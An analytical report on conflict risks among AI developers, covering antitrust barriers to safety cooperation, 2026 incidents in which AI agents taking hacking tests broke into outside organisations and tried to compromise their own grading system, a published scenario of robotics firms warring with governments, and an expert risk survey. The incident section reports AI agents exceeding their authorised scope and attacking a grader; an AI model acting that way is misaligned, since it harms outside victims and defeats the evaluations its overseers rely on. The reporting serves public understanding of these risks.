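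Developers can therefore probably warn each other about dangers, but agreeing to slow down would carry a serious legal risk. A law ordering them all to slow down would remove most of this risk and leave the decision with Congress instead of a group of competitors. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether safety cooperation needed any special protection.

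### When one company's AI breaks into another

The July attack on Hugging Face involved about 1,200 agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI research model. According to Holland & Knight, the agents were taking a test of hacking ability when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face and tried to compromise the system that graded the test. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face.

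Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September it reported a fourth incident, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites.

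The companies responded with disclosures, pauses and investigations. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own reports. US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack. *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentator's newsletter article, links the FTC's wider investigation to how developers disclosed and contained such incidents. But Axios reported that the FTC investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so the attack may not have prompted it.

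No victim is known to have attacked OpenAI or Anthropic in return, probably for several reasons. The damage was small, and nobody had ordered the break-ins, so a counterattack would have deterred no one. Hugging Face does not compete with OpenAI to build the most capable models, and at first it did not know who had attacked it. Hacking back is also a crime under American law, while a victim can legally sue or go to the police.

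So far, an intrusion has happened, but the other steps that would turn one into a catastrophe have not. The victim would have to believe that a rival had attacked on purpose and strike back instead of going to court. The fight would then have to reach systems that many people's lives depend on, such as power grids and hospitals, before anyone could stop it.

A deliberate attack would remove some of the reasons for restraint, but the victim would first have to recognise it. Suppose that nine in ten intrusions by AI agents are accidents, and that deliberate attacks target a rival's unreleased models 80% of the time, while accidental intrusions reach them only 5% of the time. A developer that finds an intruder among its unreleased models should then put the chance of a deliberate attack at 64%. It could easily mistake an accident for an attack, or believe a rival owner who ordered an attack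 and blamed it on a faulty test.

Between two American developers, even a deliberate attack would more likely lead to a lawsuit and a criminal investigation than to a counterattack. The victim could go to court, and hacking back would weaken its legal position. It might counterattack anyway if it expected the attacker to gain a decisive lead within months, because a court would then be too slow to help. In the bargaining model, a declining side has the most reason to fight when it expects such a rapid shift in power.

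An American developer and a Chinese one are the least certain to show restraint toward each other, because they have no court in common. Either government may also treat an attack on one of its leading AI companies as an attack by the other state. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could help them tell an accident from an attack. The channel would be most useful in the first days after an incident, before the victim knows whose agents were responsible.

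### Companies with robot armies

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) contains the fullest published story in which companies fight with weapons. The paper describes several ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or nearly all people, and presents them as possibilities to avoid. In the story about companies, robotics firms automate their research, then mining and manufacturing, until their robots can build more robots without outside help.

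Legislatures cannot agree on how to regulate the companies, and many employees become more loyal to their employer than to their country. When spy drones from an authoritarian state enter a company's site, the company destroys them and attacks the foreign state without permission. Its own government sends in the police, and the company secretly launches a cyberattack on that government. The government traces the attack and responds with military force. Robotics companies in other countries start fighting their own governments, and one of them eventually releases a biological weapon. It keeps a vaccine to protect its staff and to use in bargaining, but the bargaining fails and most people die.

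The companies in this story still compete with each other, but they fight governments, and their shared resentment of state control even brings them closer together. The story therefore gives more reason to fear companies that no longer need anyone else than to fear a war between platform owners.

Most of what it requires does not exist:

| What the story needs | Whether it exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|
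| AI that does most AI research | Partly |
| Humanoid robots that can do almost any human job | No |
| Robots that mine, manufacture and build more robots without outside suppliers | No |
| A private force that can resist a national army | No |
| AI that can break into well-defended government systems | Partly |
| A company with a secret biological weapon and a vaccine against it | None known |

In the story, companies learn to automate most of their AI research in 2025. In fact, Anthropic used its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. In June, Anthropic said that one of its models, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it fell short of the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons (*System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

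Making robots without outside suppliers is the hardest requirement. Developers still depend on TSMC to make most of their chips, and without TSMC they could not resist a government for long. AI-enabled coups need less, because they can use a country's existing forces.

The ending also needs more explanation. A company with a biological weapon could first threaten to use it and bargain. Releasing it would kill most of the company's customers and give every surviving government a reason to destroy the company. Leaders do make terrible mistakes when they fear for their lives, as the executives in the story do, but the story doesn't explain why the two sides could not reach a deal earlier.

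### How experts rate the danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI, conducted between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. It had three rounds, and 214 people completed all of them.

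For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, then assuming that both make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

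| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm if nothing changes | 95% confidence interval | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

"Competitive dynamics" meant developers or states racing in ways that make them more likely to release unsafe systems, which is close to the danger of haste. "Power centralisation" meant the concentration of power and resources among those who own or have access to powerful AI, including the resulting inequality. Neither category is specifically about violence between companies, and there seems to be no published estimate of that risk. Critch and Tsimerman give no probability for their story either.

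The percentages are probably too high as forecasts. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than most people and have no record of accurate predictions. Some volunteered, and only 163 of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. Each expert rated only the risks they were familiar with, so as few as 34 people rated some of them.

The threshold for a catastrophe was also low. A $100 billion loss is about a third of the value of Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic at the offer price. Forecasters in tournaments that counted only disasters killing about 800 million people or more put the chance of one by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, according to Saeri and colleagues.

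The comparison between the two risks may be more reliable than the numbers. The experts thought practical efforts would more than halve the danger from racing but cut the danger from concentrated power by only about two-fifths. One of them wrote that the companies developing AI are often also the best placed to capture its benefits, which would be hard to change with technical safeguards alone.
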